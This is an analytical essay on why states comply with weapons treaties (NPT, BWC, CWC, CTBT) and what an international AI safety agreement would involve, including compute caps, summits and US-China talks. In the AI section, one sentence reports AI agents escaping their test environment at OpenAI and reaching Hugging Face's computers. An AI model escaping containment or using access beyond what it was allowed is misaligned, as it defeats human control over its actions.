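Researchers found that the non-proliferation regime, meaning the NPT and the agreements around it, discourages states without a nuclear weapons programme from starting one and from getting a bomb. It also makes states that already have a programme less likely to abandon it. Nuclear latency, the ability to build a weapon, made states more likely to try to build one but also more likely to stop, since a country with the skills and equipment to restart a programme loses less by giving it up.

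Made-up rates show how the findings on the regime fit together. Suppose that 5 per cent of states outside start a programme each year and that 20 per cent of existing programmes end. Ignoring the few that succeed, the share of states with a programme will settle where starts balance stops, at

5 / (5 + 20) = 20 per cent.

Suppose that inside the regime only 1 per cent of states without programmes start one, but only 10 per cent of programmes end. The share of states with programmes settles at 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9 per cent. The regime then cuts the rate of new starts by four-fifths but the number of programmes by only a little more than half, which still makes it well worth having.

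The likeliest reason the treaty would make nuclear weapons harder to give up is another kind of screening. If rules and inspections put off governments with a mild interest in the bomb, the members that start anyway will be the most determined, and they would have been slow to stop with or without the treaty. A second possibility is that a member who gives up has to admit breaking the treaty. Brazil, as a non-member, could let a military project lapse without having broken the NPT, whereas Libya had to admit to nearly three decades of violations. Gaddafi was overthrown and killed eight years after giving up Libya's programme, which will not have encouraged others to do the same.

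These explanations have different practical consequences. If determination is the cause, inspectors and enforcers should expect the cheats they catch to be difficult, and not blame the treaty. If having to confess is the obstacle, the Board's lenient treatment of Libya and South Korea in 2004 was good policy as well as a favour to friendly governments. Mattiacci and Jones compared rates across countries, so we can't tell from their work what a government feared.

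### Keeping a promise because others do

Kaplow begins *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) by asking why nearly every state belongs to the NPT and very few cheat, even though the treaty lacks many features of effective international institutions (William & Mary, *Professor Kaplow Publishes New Book*). It has no court, for example, and it covers a subject on which governments are especially secretive. Some governments also gave up a weapon that might have protected them in the future.

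In the chapter *Compliance*, Kaplow (2022) argues that members' behaviour depends partly on how they see other members behave. Each is willing to comply only as long as the others do, but none knows beforehand how well the others will comply. Each year without a violation makes members more confident in one another, while a run of violations makes cheating more attractive to everyone. Kaplow supports the argument with statistical tests on weapons programmes among NPT members and with the history of Japan's thinking about the bomb.

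Screening can also help a treaty constrain its members, which is a different relation from the one in von Stein's study. If a treaty attracted mostly states with no interest in weapons, their record of compliance could still reassure a more nervous member that its neighbours were not arming, and so help to restrain it. Switzerland waited for others to ratify before it did so itself, and it would make little sense to treat the neighbours that ratified early as irrelevant because they had never wanted a bomb.

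Testing whether membership changes behaviour is hard because states' records would also be good if something else, such as fear of American sanctions, left few of them wanting nuclear weapons. Violations would then stay rare from year to year, whether or not anyone monitored compliance.

Japan shows how hard it is to distinguish the explanations. It hesitated to ratify the treaty after India's nuclear test in 1974, and ratified in 1976 once suppliers had tightened their rules. On Kaplow's reading, Japan doubted the treaty when the treaty's record was bad and committed itself when that record recovered.

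Levite offers a rival reading in *Never Say Never Again*, arguing that the wave of new nuclear states predicted in the 1960s failed to appear mainly because Washington created a political climate that discouraged it. On this view, Japan, which relied on American protection and imported fuel, ratified when Washington stopped encouraging delay. The treaty's record would then have mattered little, beyond giving Tokyo politicians something to quote.

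Both explanations fit the dates of the 1970s, because the Americans changed their minds in the same months that the rules became stricter. Later events slightly favour the American explanation. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and soon escaped most of the penalties. North Korea, a far more dangerous neighbour for Japan, left the treaty and tested its own weapon in 2006. Japan worried about the treaty after these shocks but kept to it, and its alliance with the United States had not changed.

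Kaplow could fairly reply that one defector in more than thirty years is still a good record. A clearer test would be a period when American protection became doubtful while other members kept their promises, or the reverse. Japan now has less trust in Washington and also faces an unresolved violation in Iran, so even if it changed its policy, historians might still disagree about the cause.

The old estimates may also no longer apply. Kaplow argues in more recent work that the motives for seeking nuclear weapons and the ways of getting them have changed over time. Between 1970 and 2000, the members that cheated were mostly isolated or authoritarian governments working in secret. The friendly countries on Dalton's list are mostly rich, and they debate nuclear weapons in newspapers. Fuhrmann and Lupu's threatened, moderately wealthy state is not much like any of these countries.

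## Chemical, biological and test-ban treaties with equal obligations

If the NPT's unequal terms weaken commitment, governments should be more likely to comply with treaties that set the same rules for everyone. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) ban those weapons for all members, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans nuclear explosions for all. Compliance with the three treaties has varied widely. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme as a member of the BWC, and Syria used nerve gas after joining the CWC. Almost every state has obeyed the test ban, although the CTBT has never taken effect.

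### The Soviet biological programme

The BWC has been in force since 1975 and has 189 members, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques : l'OTAN manque de transparence selon Dmitri Medvedev* (2026). It forbids them to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Members submit voluntary yearly declarations about their laboratories. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council.

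The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of the three governments that kept its official records. At about the time it joined, it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug research organisation where tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases as weapons.

Outsiders got their first clue in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but Western scientists argued about the cause for more than a decade. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and told the Americans more. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the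 military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson later showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

Russia promised in September 1992 to end the programme and to let American and British experts visit its sites. The visits stopped within a few years, and the visitors never got into the main military laboratories.

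Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was secretly making biological weapons too. The United States had given them up in 1969, but the BWC had no way to verify this. In Carnegie and Carson's terms, the Soviet Union behaved like a state that arms because it thinks its rival has armed, though it might well have cheated anyway. South Africa, also a BWC member, ran a smaller secret programme in the 1980s.

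The Soviet Union broke the BWC while it was helping to enforce the NPT. The NPT barred it from sharing its nuclear weapons, which it had no wish to do, but the BWC required it to give up weapons that its generals wanted. What it stood to lose under each treaty explains this behaviour better than whether the treaty was fair.

### Why the talks on inspections failed in 2001

In 1994 members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) decided to negotiate a way of checking compliance. A working paper from the BWC Special Conference (1994) records general support for a group open to all members. A draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) would have required each member to declare its activities to a new organisation, but members had not yet agreed to use the word "verification".

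By 2001 the chairman had a complete text, with compulsory declarations, visits to laboratories, and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected it that July, which was enough to stop it because the group worked by consensus. American officials argued that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would expose trade secrets and research on defences against biological attack. In December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the members suspended that year's review conference.

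The technical objection to verifying a ban on biological weapons was serious. The IAEA can count uranium because a bomb needs many kilograms of it and enriching it takes a large plant. But bacteria that divide every half hour multiply about a millionfold in ten hours, so with enough nutrients one gram becomes a tonne. A government can therefore destroy its stock before inspectors arrive and regrow it from a sample that fits in a freezer, using equipment that also makes vaccines.

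But inspections can be useful even if they sometimes miss violations. In Verdier's model, a treaty can deter cheating with only some chance of detecting it, as long as the penalty is heavy enough given that chance. Inspections of Biopreparat's factories would probably have raised suspicions long before 1989.

The American objection also shows how equal rules can burden states unequally. The United States had the largest drug industry and a large biodefence programme, so inspectors would have had more to see there than almost anywhere else. Under the NPT, the states with least to hide complain that others escape inspection, whereas in the BWC talks a powerful state objected to being inspected on the same terms as the rest.

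### Where the talks stand in 2026

Members did not formally discuss verification again for about twenty years, according to UNIDIR. The Arms Control Association reports that in 2022 they set up a working group on strengthening the treaty and gave ten of its sixty days to compliance and verification. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that the group failed to adopt its final report in December 2025. The group met again in February and August 2026, and its last session runs from 7 to 11 December.

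The group is not negotiating inspections yet. Its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) recommends a second group, open to all members, to develop verification measures, "including possible legally-binding measures". The second group would report to the review conference after next. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), that conference is due in 2032, and the chairman would like some decisions to take effect at the 2027 conference instead. Even if the current talks succeed, members could still be discussing how to check compliance thirty years after the first attempt collapsed.

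Iran and Russia have been the main objectors. In 2025 CBW Events described Iran's position as substantive, whereas Russia seemed to be using procedure to prevent discussion. In August 2026 the United States again raised questions about the words "legally-binding". India asked that any verification apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner". Delegates then accepted a Dutch compromise on what the new group should discuss, according to a United Nations transcript.

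By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft, formally or informally, but none of the agreed paragraphs counts unless every member accepts the whole report. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) quotes Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warning that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding".

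Much of the remaining disagreement resembles disputes among NPT members. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that some states want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others insist on their right to refuse exports. Brazil and Argentina made the same complaint about access to nuclear technology in the 1960s. The BWC gives no state special legal rights, but it can't ensure that every country has a biotechnology industry.

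### What the chemical treaty achieved

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. It bans chemical weapons, sets a deadline for destroying existing ones, and gives inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) access to declared stocks and to ordinary chemical plants. Any member can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, which that member can't refuse. No government asked for one in the treaty's first twenty-five years.

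Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, most of them Russian and American. Both countries missed the final deadline of 2012, but inspectors kept monitoring the destruction until Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Dissatisfied members of the NPT have long wanted Article VI to lead to nuclear disarmament on similar terms, with a deadline and inspections.

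The CWC may have succeeded because its terms were equal, because it had inspectors and deadlines, or because Washington and Moscow no longer thought chemical weapons worth keeping. The last reason probably mattered most, since both governments had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks. Without the treaty, though, neither would have had to prove to other countries that it had finished.

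### Syria's use of gas

Syria joined the CWC in 2013 to avoid air strikes, which Western governments were threatening after a suspected sarin attack that August killed more than 1,000 people in Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. According to The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026), Syria agreed to join and to surrender its declared weapons under American and Russian pressure. The OPCW finished removing and destroying the declared stock in 2014 but later documented further attacks with sarin and chlorine, as the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat notes.

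Bashar al-Assad's government kept part of its chemical arsenal. It declared 26 sites, and the OPCW later said it had reason to believe there were about 100 more, according to AP (2026). Chlorine, by contrast, was legal for Syria to own because industry uses it widely, and Syria broke the treaty only by using it as a weapon.

A joint UN and OPCW team blamed Syria for several chemical attacks, including one with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the Security Council. The CWC's members got around the veto in 2018 by voting to let the OPCW name those responsible for attacks in Syria. In 2020 the OPCW's investigators found that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah. Syria and Russia denied that Syrian forces had used gas.

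In April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office. No member had lost its voting rights before. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls the measure largely symbolic, which is fair, since it came eight years after Ghouta and did not make the government open its hidden sites. American, British and French air strikes in 2018 had not done so either.

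The hidden weapons, like Syria's undeclared nuclear material, came to light after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government reopened its mission to the OPCW in November 2025 and let inspectors establish a permanent presence. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. Its Executive Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July, by consensus according to a report by Syria's state news agency, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026). The Council also approved plans to destroy some of the newly declared material at a site north of Damascus.

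The treaty's duties are equal, but Russia, a more powerful member, has been punished less. Britain holds Russia responsible for a 2018 attack with Novichok, a nerve agent, on a former spy living in England. In July 2026 Britain was still imposing its own penalties, this time on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in a 2023 election but has kept its vote.

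### A test ban that works without being in force

The CTBT bans all nuclear explosions, however small. It takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine have not. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted the same standing as the United States. It remained a signatory and promised not to test unless the United States did.

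*UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports 179 ratifications and more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, fewer than 12 of them in the past three decades. Lendon's *Good news* (2026) counts two tests each by India and Pakistan in 1998 and six by North Korea, the most recent on 3 September 2017. None of the three had signed the treaty. In January 2026 the world passed its previous record for the longest period without a nuclear test.

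Most of the 179 had no bomb to test, so screening explains their compliance. The United States, Russia and China are more informative cases because each has stopped testing without being fully bound. The ban favours the states that already know most about nuclear weapons. The United States has carried out 1,030 tests, Russia and the Soviet Union 715, and China 45, so one more test would add about 0.1 per cent to the American total and more than 2 per cent to the Chinese. Experts quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) warned that if the United States resumed testing, other states would follow and get a chance to catch up.

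India made a similar argument against the test-ban treaty in 1996. The treaty's rule was the same for everyone, but India thought the bargain unequal because the nuclear powers could go on improving their weapons with computers and had accepted no date for disarming. India blocked the text's adoption at the Geneva negotiations, so supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

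### The testing dispute of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 President Trump said he had instructed the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with Russia and China, and accused both of testing in secret, which they deny. A week later President Vladimir Putin told his military to prepare for tests, according to Lendon, though a Russian deputy foreign minister said Russia would test only if the United States did so first.

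In February 2026, US assistant secretary of state Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a tremor of magnitude 2.75 near China's Lop Nur test site on 22 June 2020. He said that it looked like a single explosion, not an earthquake or mining, and that China was preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons. He accused China of "decoupling", which means setting off a bomb in a large cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. According to the Bulgarian news site Vesti, which reported the speech, CSIS had studied satellite images of the site and found no conclusive evidence for or against the claim.

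A rough calculation shows why the cavity matters. For an explosion packed tightly into hard rock, seismologists often use

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y,

where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in thousands of tons of TNT. A magnitude of 2.75 gives a Y of about 0.005, or 5 tons, which ordinary chemical explosives could produce. A large enough cavity can weaken the signal about 70 times, so the same tremor could come from a bomb of roughly 380 tons. Yeaw's figure of hundreds of tons is therefore possible, but only if China used such a cavity, and the tremor alone can't show that it did.

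Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the CTBT's monitoring network, says the network can detect even a relatively small nuclear explosion anywhere, and that any state that tested a weapon would be found out (AP, *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning*, 2026). That seems too confident for explosions as small and well muffled as the one Yeaw described. The treaty allows inspectors to visit a suspect site, but only once it is in force. The United States and China are among the nine countries preventing that, so each has helped to block the inspection that could settle their dispute.

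On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the American agency in charge of nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). The explosives were placed in a large cavity about 300 metres down to imitate decoupling (Türkiye Gazetesi, *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*). The United States had still not said clearly whether it would resume nuclear tests.

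### The four treaties compared

| Treaty | Same rules for every member? | Inspection | Punishment | Known or alleged cheating by members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | No; five members may keep nuclear weapons | IAEA checks on non-nuclear members, with wider access optional | No set penalty; the IAEA's Board can report a state to the Security Council | Seven sought weapons or stand accused of it; North Korea tested a bomb after announcing its withdrawal |
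| BWC | Yes | None; voluntary declarations | Complaint to the Security Council | The Soviet Union and South Africa ran secret programmes |
| CWC | Yes, including the duty to destroy stocks | Routine inspection of declared sites; challenge inspections, so far unused | Members can suspend a state's rights by a two-thirds vote, with no veto | Syria hid weapons and used gas; Britain accuses Russia of poisonings |
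| CTBT (not in force) | Yes | Worldwide sensors; no visits to suspect sites until the treaty is in force | None yet | No proven test by a signatory; the United States accuses China and Russia |

Equal rules did not prevent serious cheating. The Soviet Union feared its rival, and Syria was fighting a civil war. Neither is known to have cheated because it thought the treaty it broke was unfair.

Equal rules also did not make members much more willing to punish violations. Syria allows a comparison because it broke two treaties. In 2011, half of the governments taking part in the IAEA Board's vote supported finding Syria in breach over its secret reactor. In 2021, 64 per cent of those taking part in the OPCW's vote (87 of 136) supported suspending it. The difference is modest, and by 2021 investigators had tied Syria's air force to gas attacks on its own people, a worse offence than an unfinished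 reactor and easier to condemn.

The best evidence that inequality matters is that India and Brazil accept inspections when every member of a treaty has to. India calls the NPT discriminatory and has never joined it, but it joined the CWC, admitted to having chemical weapons, and destroyed them under inspection by 2009. Brazil refuses the Additional Protocol while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals, but it lets OPCW inspectors into its chemical plants.

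India's refusal to sign the CTBT complicates this, because it should have signed if equal terms were enough. It joined the equal treaty under which it had to give up little and rejected the one that would have stopped it developing nuclear weapons. Brazil's case is easier to interpret, since the Protocol would burden it little, but it is only one country.

Four treaties are too few to separate the effects of equality, inspection and punishment, especially when the weapons differ so much. Whether a treaty's obligations are equal also depends partly on how much governments value the weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union could accept an equal ban on biological weapons because they had nuclear ones, and the Soviet Union still violated it. When other states wrote an equal ban on nuclear weapons, the TPNW, none of the nuclear-armed states joined. Evidence of cheating is also uneven. Without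 Pasechnik's defection, the BWC would have looked much more successful in 1990 than it was.

The treaties also affect one another. Egypt has stayed out of the CWC, which would bind it on the same terms as every other member, largely because Israel remains outside the NPT. A comparison that treats the CWC as a separate test of equal obligations would miss this reason.

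## What an AI safety agreement would ask, and who would dispute it

No treaty limits how capable an AI system may become, but researchers have proposed several. Most concern frontier AI, the most capable systems, which a few companies in the United States and China build. Events in 2026 made the proposals more urgent. During a test in July, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their test environment at the American company OpenAI and reached the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's scientific panel on AI called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing human control, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

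The proposals resemble the NPT in outline. Some states and companies would accept limits, and in return others would share benefits, offer security or accept limits too. Governments have not started negotiating such a bargain, but they already disagree about whether it would be fair.

### What the proposals would exchange

The simplest proposal is a cap on the computing power used in training, which is easier to measure than the abilities of the finished model. Developers train frontier models by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap signed by the NATO countries and China. The cap would slow AI development without stopping it, because developers could still improve their data and methods. Each signatory would give up its largest training runs in return for the others' restraint. Finke expects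 the signatories to press other states to join, since the risks would fall on everyone, not only on the countries that build the systems.

Some proposals specifically address superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers draft treaty language for governments that want to stop anyone from building it too soon. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

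Two other plans are closer to the NPT's exchange. Hatz (2025) describes both in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme, members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together deny chips and other essential inputs to states that stay out. "NPT+", by Emery-Xu and colleagues, would let advanced AI spread to a limited extent, with norms for its use and a way of sharing the benefits.

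Robert Trager (2026), who works on AI governance at Oxford, sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. Writing in *Foreign Affairs*, he proposes a body that would set safety standards, certify the countries whose laws meet them, and ask members to trade AI technology only with those countries. He models it on the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering. The G7 governments created the task force in 1989 with one paragraph of a summit declaration, and about 200 jurisdictions have since committed to its standards.

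### Who would give up what

An example with made-up numbers shows how much an agreement's design matters. Suppose the largest training run in the United States uses 100 units of computing power, the largest in China 40, and the largest in a country without a frontier developer 2. Suppose each would triple within a year if unconstrained.

| Largest training run | United States | China | A country without a frontier developer |
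|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 40 | 2 |
| In a year, with no agreement | 300 | 120 | 6 |
| In a year, with a cap of 100 | 100 | 100 | 6 |
| In a year, with a cap of 100 and no new chips for the other two | 100 | 40 | 2 |

With the cap alone, the United States gives up 200 units and its lead, China gives up 20 units and matches the United States, and the third country gives up nothing. If the United States and its partners also stop selling chips, China gives up 80 units, the third country gives up 4, and the three countries keep their current ranking. The cap is the same for everyone in both cases, so the chip controls would create the permanent second tier.

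Real controls don't stop everything, and a model's abilities depend on more than computing power. But the example shows why Washington and Beijing can each believe the other would gain from an agreement.

Developers would also lose some freedom to decide what to train and when to release it. Trager's plan relies on withholding Dutch chipmaking machines, German optical equipment and South Korean memory chips from countries that fall short of its standards, so the firms that make them would lose those sales.

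### What governments have signed

Governments have held four AI summits since 2023, and their declarations are all voluntary.

| Summit | What the signatories accepted | Who signed and who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, Britain, November 2023 | Frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers would work on shared thresholds for severe risks | 27 countries and the EU; China attended but did not sign |
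| Paris, February 2025 | AI should be open, inclusive and sustainable | About 60 signatories, including China and India; the United States and Britain refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI should be secure and trustworthy, and its benefits should reach everyone | 89 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |

Britain hosted the first summit but refused to sign the text at the third because it thought the text contained too little on global governance and national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry.

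The New Delhi declaration was initially endorsed by 86 countries, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Three more had joined a few days later, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). The declaration contains no concrete commitments. *Global AI Summit Show Optimism* (2026) describes the meeting as a decisive shift from hazards to spreading the benefits of AI. Across the summits, the number of signatories grew as the text asked for less, which fits Downs and colleagues' argument, though the summits also invited more countries over time.

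### The United States and China

The United States and China first held AI talks under President Joe Biden. American experts wanted to discuss safety and the Chinese wanted to discuss export controls, according to Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at the time (quoted in Tech Times, *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks*, 2026). In May 2026 President Trump returned from Beijing saying he and President Xi Jinping had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails".

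After a summit in Washington in September, the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for all AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both steps. By mid-November the incident channel was still not working, and the two governments communicated largely through direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

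Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) called them "minimum". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported a more general remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

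The Shenzhen agreement has no text, so nobody can say whether either side has broken it. Members of the NPT have a text, and they have still argued for decades over a single vague sentence in Article VI.

### The UN's part

UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of principles that covers AI, in 2024. They later set up an independent scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in 2026. The General Assembly is due to hold an informal meeting on AI on 15 December, and the next dialogue is in May 2027. At the Assembly's September session, several leaders called for pacing AI development. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed these calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but said practical solutions were needed.

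Autonomous weapons have a separate process. In September, ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on a legally binding instrument, according to Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). In November, governments agreed to start developing rules but left open whether the rules would be binding.

None of these declarations, dialogues or principles is legally binding. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how capable systems may become. The EU's AI Act and some American state laws bind companies, but they are regional or domestic laws, so China and most other countries have promised nothing under them.

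### The fear of a permanent second tier

Governments without frontier AI developers were suspicious of the word "safety" from early on. Renata Dwan, who helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact for the UN, recalls in Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that developing countries asked whether safety was a way to block their access to a powerful technology. Some wondered whether they were being offered another non-proliferation treaty. Brazil raised a similar worry about nuclear technology in 1968.

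The worry has some basis. In June 2026 the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Foreign customers learned that their access depended on a decision in Washington, as Italy and Japan had learned with uranium in the 1970s.

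However, many of these governments want international rules. Delegates from Guyana, Somalia, Sierra Leone, Algeria and Panama asked for rules that would ensure fairness and prevent dominance by a few countries or companies, according to Digital Watch's *UN urges global rules to ensure AI benefits humanity*. Dwan also sees growing agreement that safety needs discussion. These governments object mainly to rules that others write. Tech Policy Press' *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva* similarly complains that much AI diplomacy treats developing countries as something for Washington and Beijing to compete over.

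Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that these countries can't counter American and Chinese dominance, but can strengthen their position by agreeing on shared safety baselines. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) suggests a way to gain more leverage. India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members could require independent audits and tests before release in return for access to their combined markets.

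This is more leverage than the non-nuclear states had once the NPT became permanent, because AI companies need customers. But refusing their products would also hurt the countries that did it, particularly those that want AI for development. The threat would work only if both American and Chinese companies faced it. Otherwise a country that turned away one side's models would buy the other's.

### China's objection to chip controls

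China's main complaint is about chips. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced chips but licenses some others, and it tightened the rules again just before the Shenzhen meeting. That week it also signed an agreement with nine partners to protect AI supply chains, and a Chinese spokesperson objected to "closed, exclusive groupings". Beijing has accused Washington of trying to suppress Chinese companies and build an AI "monopoly", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

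Chinese leaders therefore tend to see talk of safety rules as an attempt to slow China down. The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks these leaders do not see AI as a threat to humanity's existence and worry more that it could be used to stir up a mass movement against the Communist Party. That may be changing, as the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay in November warning that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival.

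McGuire believes that China won't negotiate in good faith and mainly wants chips. Even if that is true, the complaint isn't necessarily baseless, as with Iran's complaints at NPT conferences. MacCarthy and Schonander, in *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, recommend keeping export controls out of the safety talks and having experts exchange testing methods. Separating the two seems right for exchanging methods, but it would not work for a cap on training, because the two sides would have to count chips.

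### America's objection to brakes

Trump told reporters in September that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead over China at a year or more and saw China's interest in talks as an attempt to stop American progress. Finke assumes a lead of about seven months. If Finke's figure is closer, the United States has a smaller lead to lose than Trump thinks, though it would still give up the most computing power under a cap.

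In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but also that AI had some bad elements and needed watching. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, disagrees with him and has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers, objects more specifically that the United States could check Soviet promises about nuclear weapons, but with China and AI "we don't have trust and we can't verify". However, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can limit frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Sacks is right that no such system exists today, but the nuclear inspectors of 1970 could not have found Iraq's secret programme either. His argument is a good reason not to rely on Chinese promises yet, but a poor reason not to work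 on ways to check them.

### Companies and their competitors

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, called for international cooperation at the UN in September. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* explains why they want others to act with them. A company that delays a release or spends heavily on safety may lose users and investors to its rivals, and some of these companies are preparing to go public. Countries face the same problem with one another.

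OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their products in China and say the United States must protect its lead, but they also ask for Chinese cooperation on safety. In the made-up table, this is close to asking China to accept the last row. China might still agree if it feared an accident enough or got something else in return.

### Authors who use the nuclear comparison

Many proposals borrow from the NPT. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the treaty and its inspectors, along with the chemical weapons treaty, among the strongest precedents for an enforceable AI agreement. It argues that nuclear energy, like AI, was both dangerous and useful. Like the NPT, the draft treaty on superintelligence leaves the details of inspection to later agreements.

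Finke uses the comparison to explain why governments might accept intrusive checks. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or more, and Finke argues that such fears led states to accept international inspectors. Fear probably explains why the superpowers wanted the treaty, but it is a weaker explanation for Italy, Japan and South Korea, which joined when suppliers threatened to withhold fuel or reactors.

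Hatz thinks the comparison can be useful even if the two technologies aren't alike. The main warning from nuclear history comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. In Hatz's account, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They think the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from stopping the spread of the bomb, and they see no similar basis for an AI agreement yet. China's charge of "monopoly" fits this reading.

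### Authors who reject it

Critics reply that AI is software with uses across the economy, that companies develop it, and that no event like Hiroshima has made governments agree about the danger. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that nobody can inspect a model the way they inspect a reactor. It adds that chip controls did not stop China, where SMIC was making advanced chips for a Huawei phone within a year. Trager prefers financial and aviation bodies as templates because they check governments' rules without sending inspectors into companies.

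| | Nuclear weapons under the NPT | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What others can control | Uranium, plutonium and the plants that make them | Chips and large training runs, but hardly the finished model |
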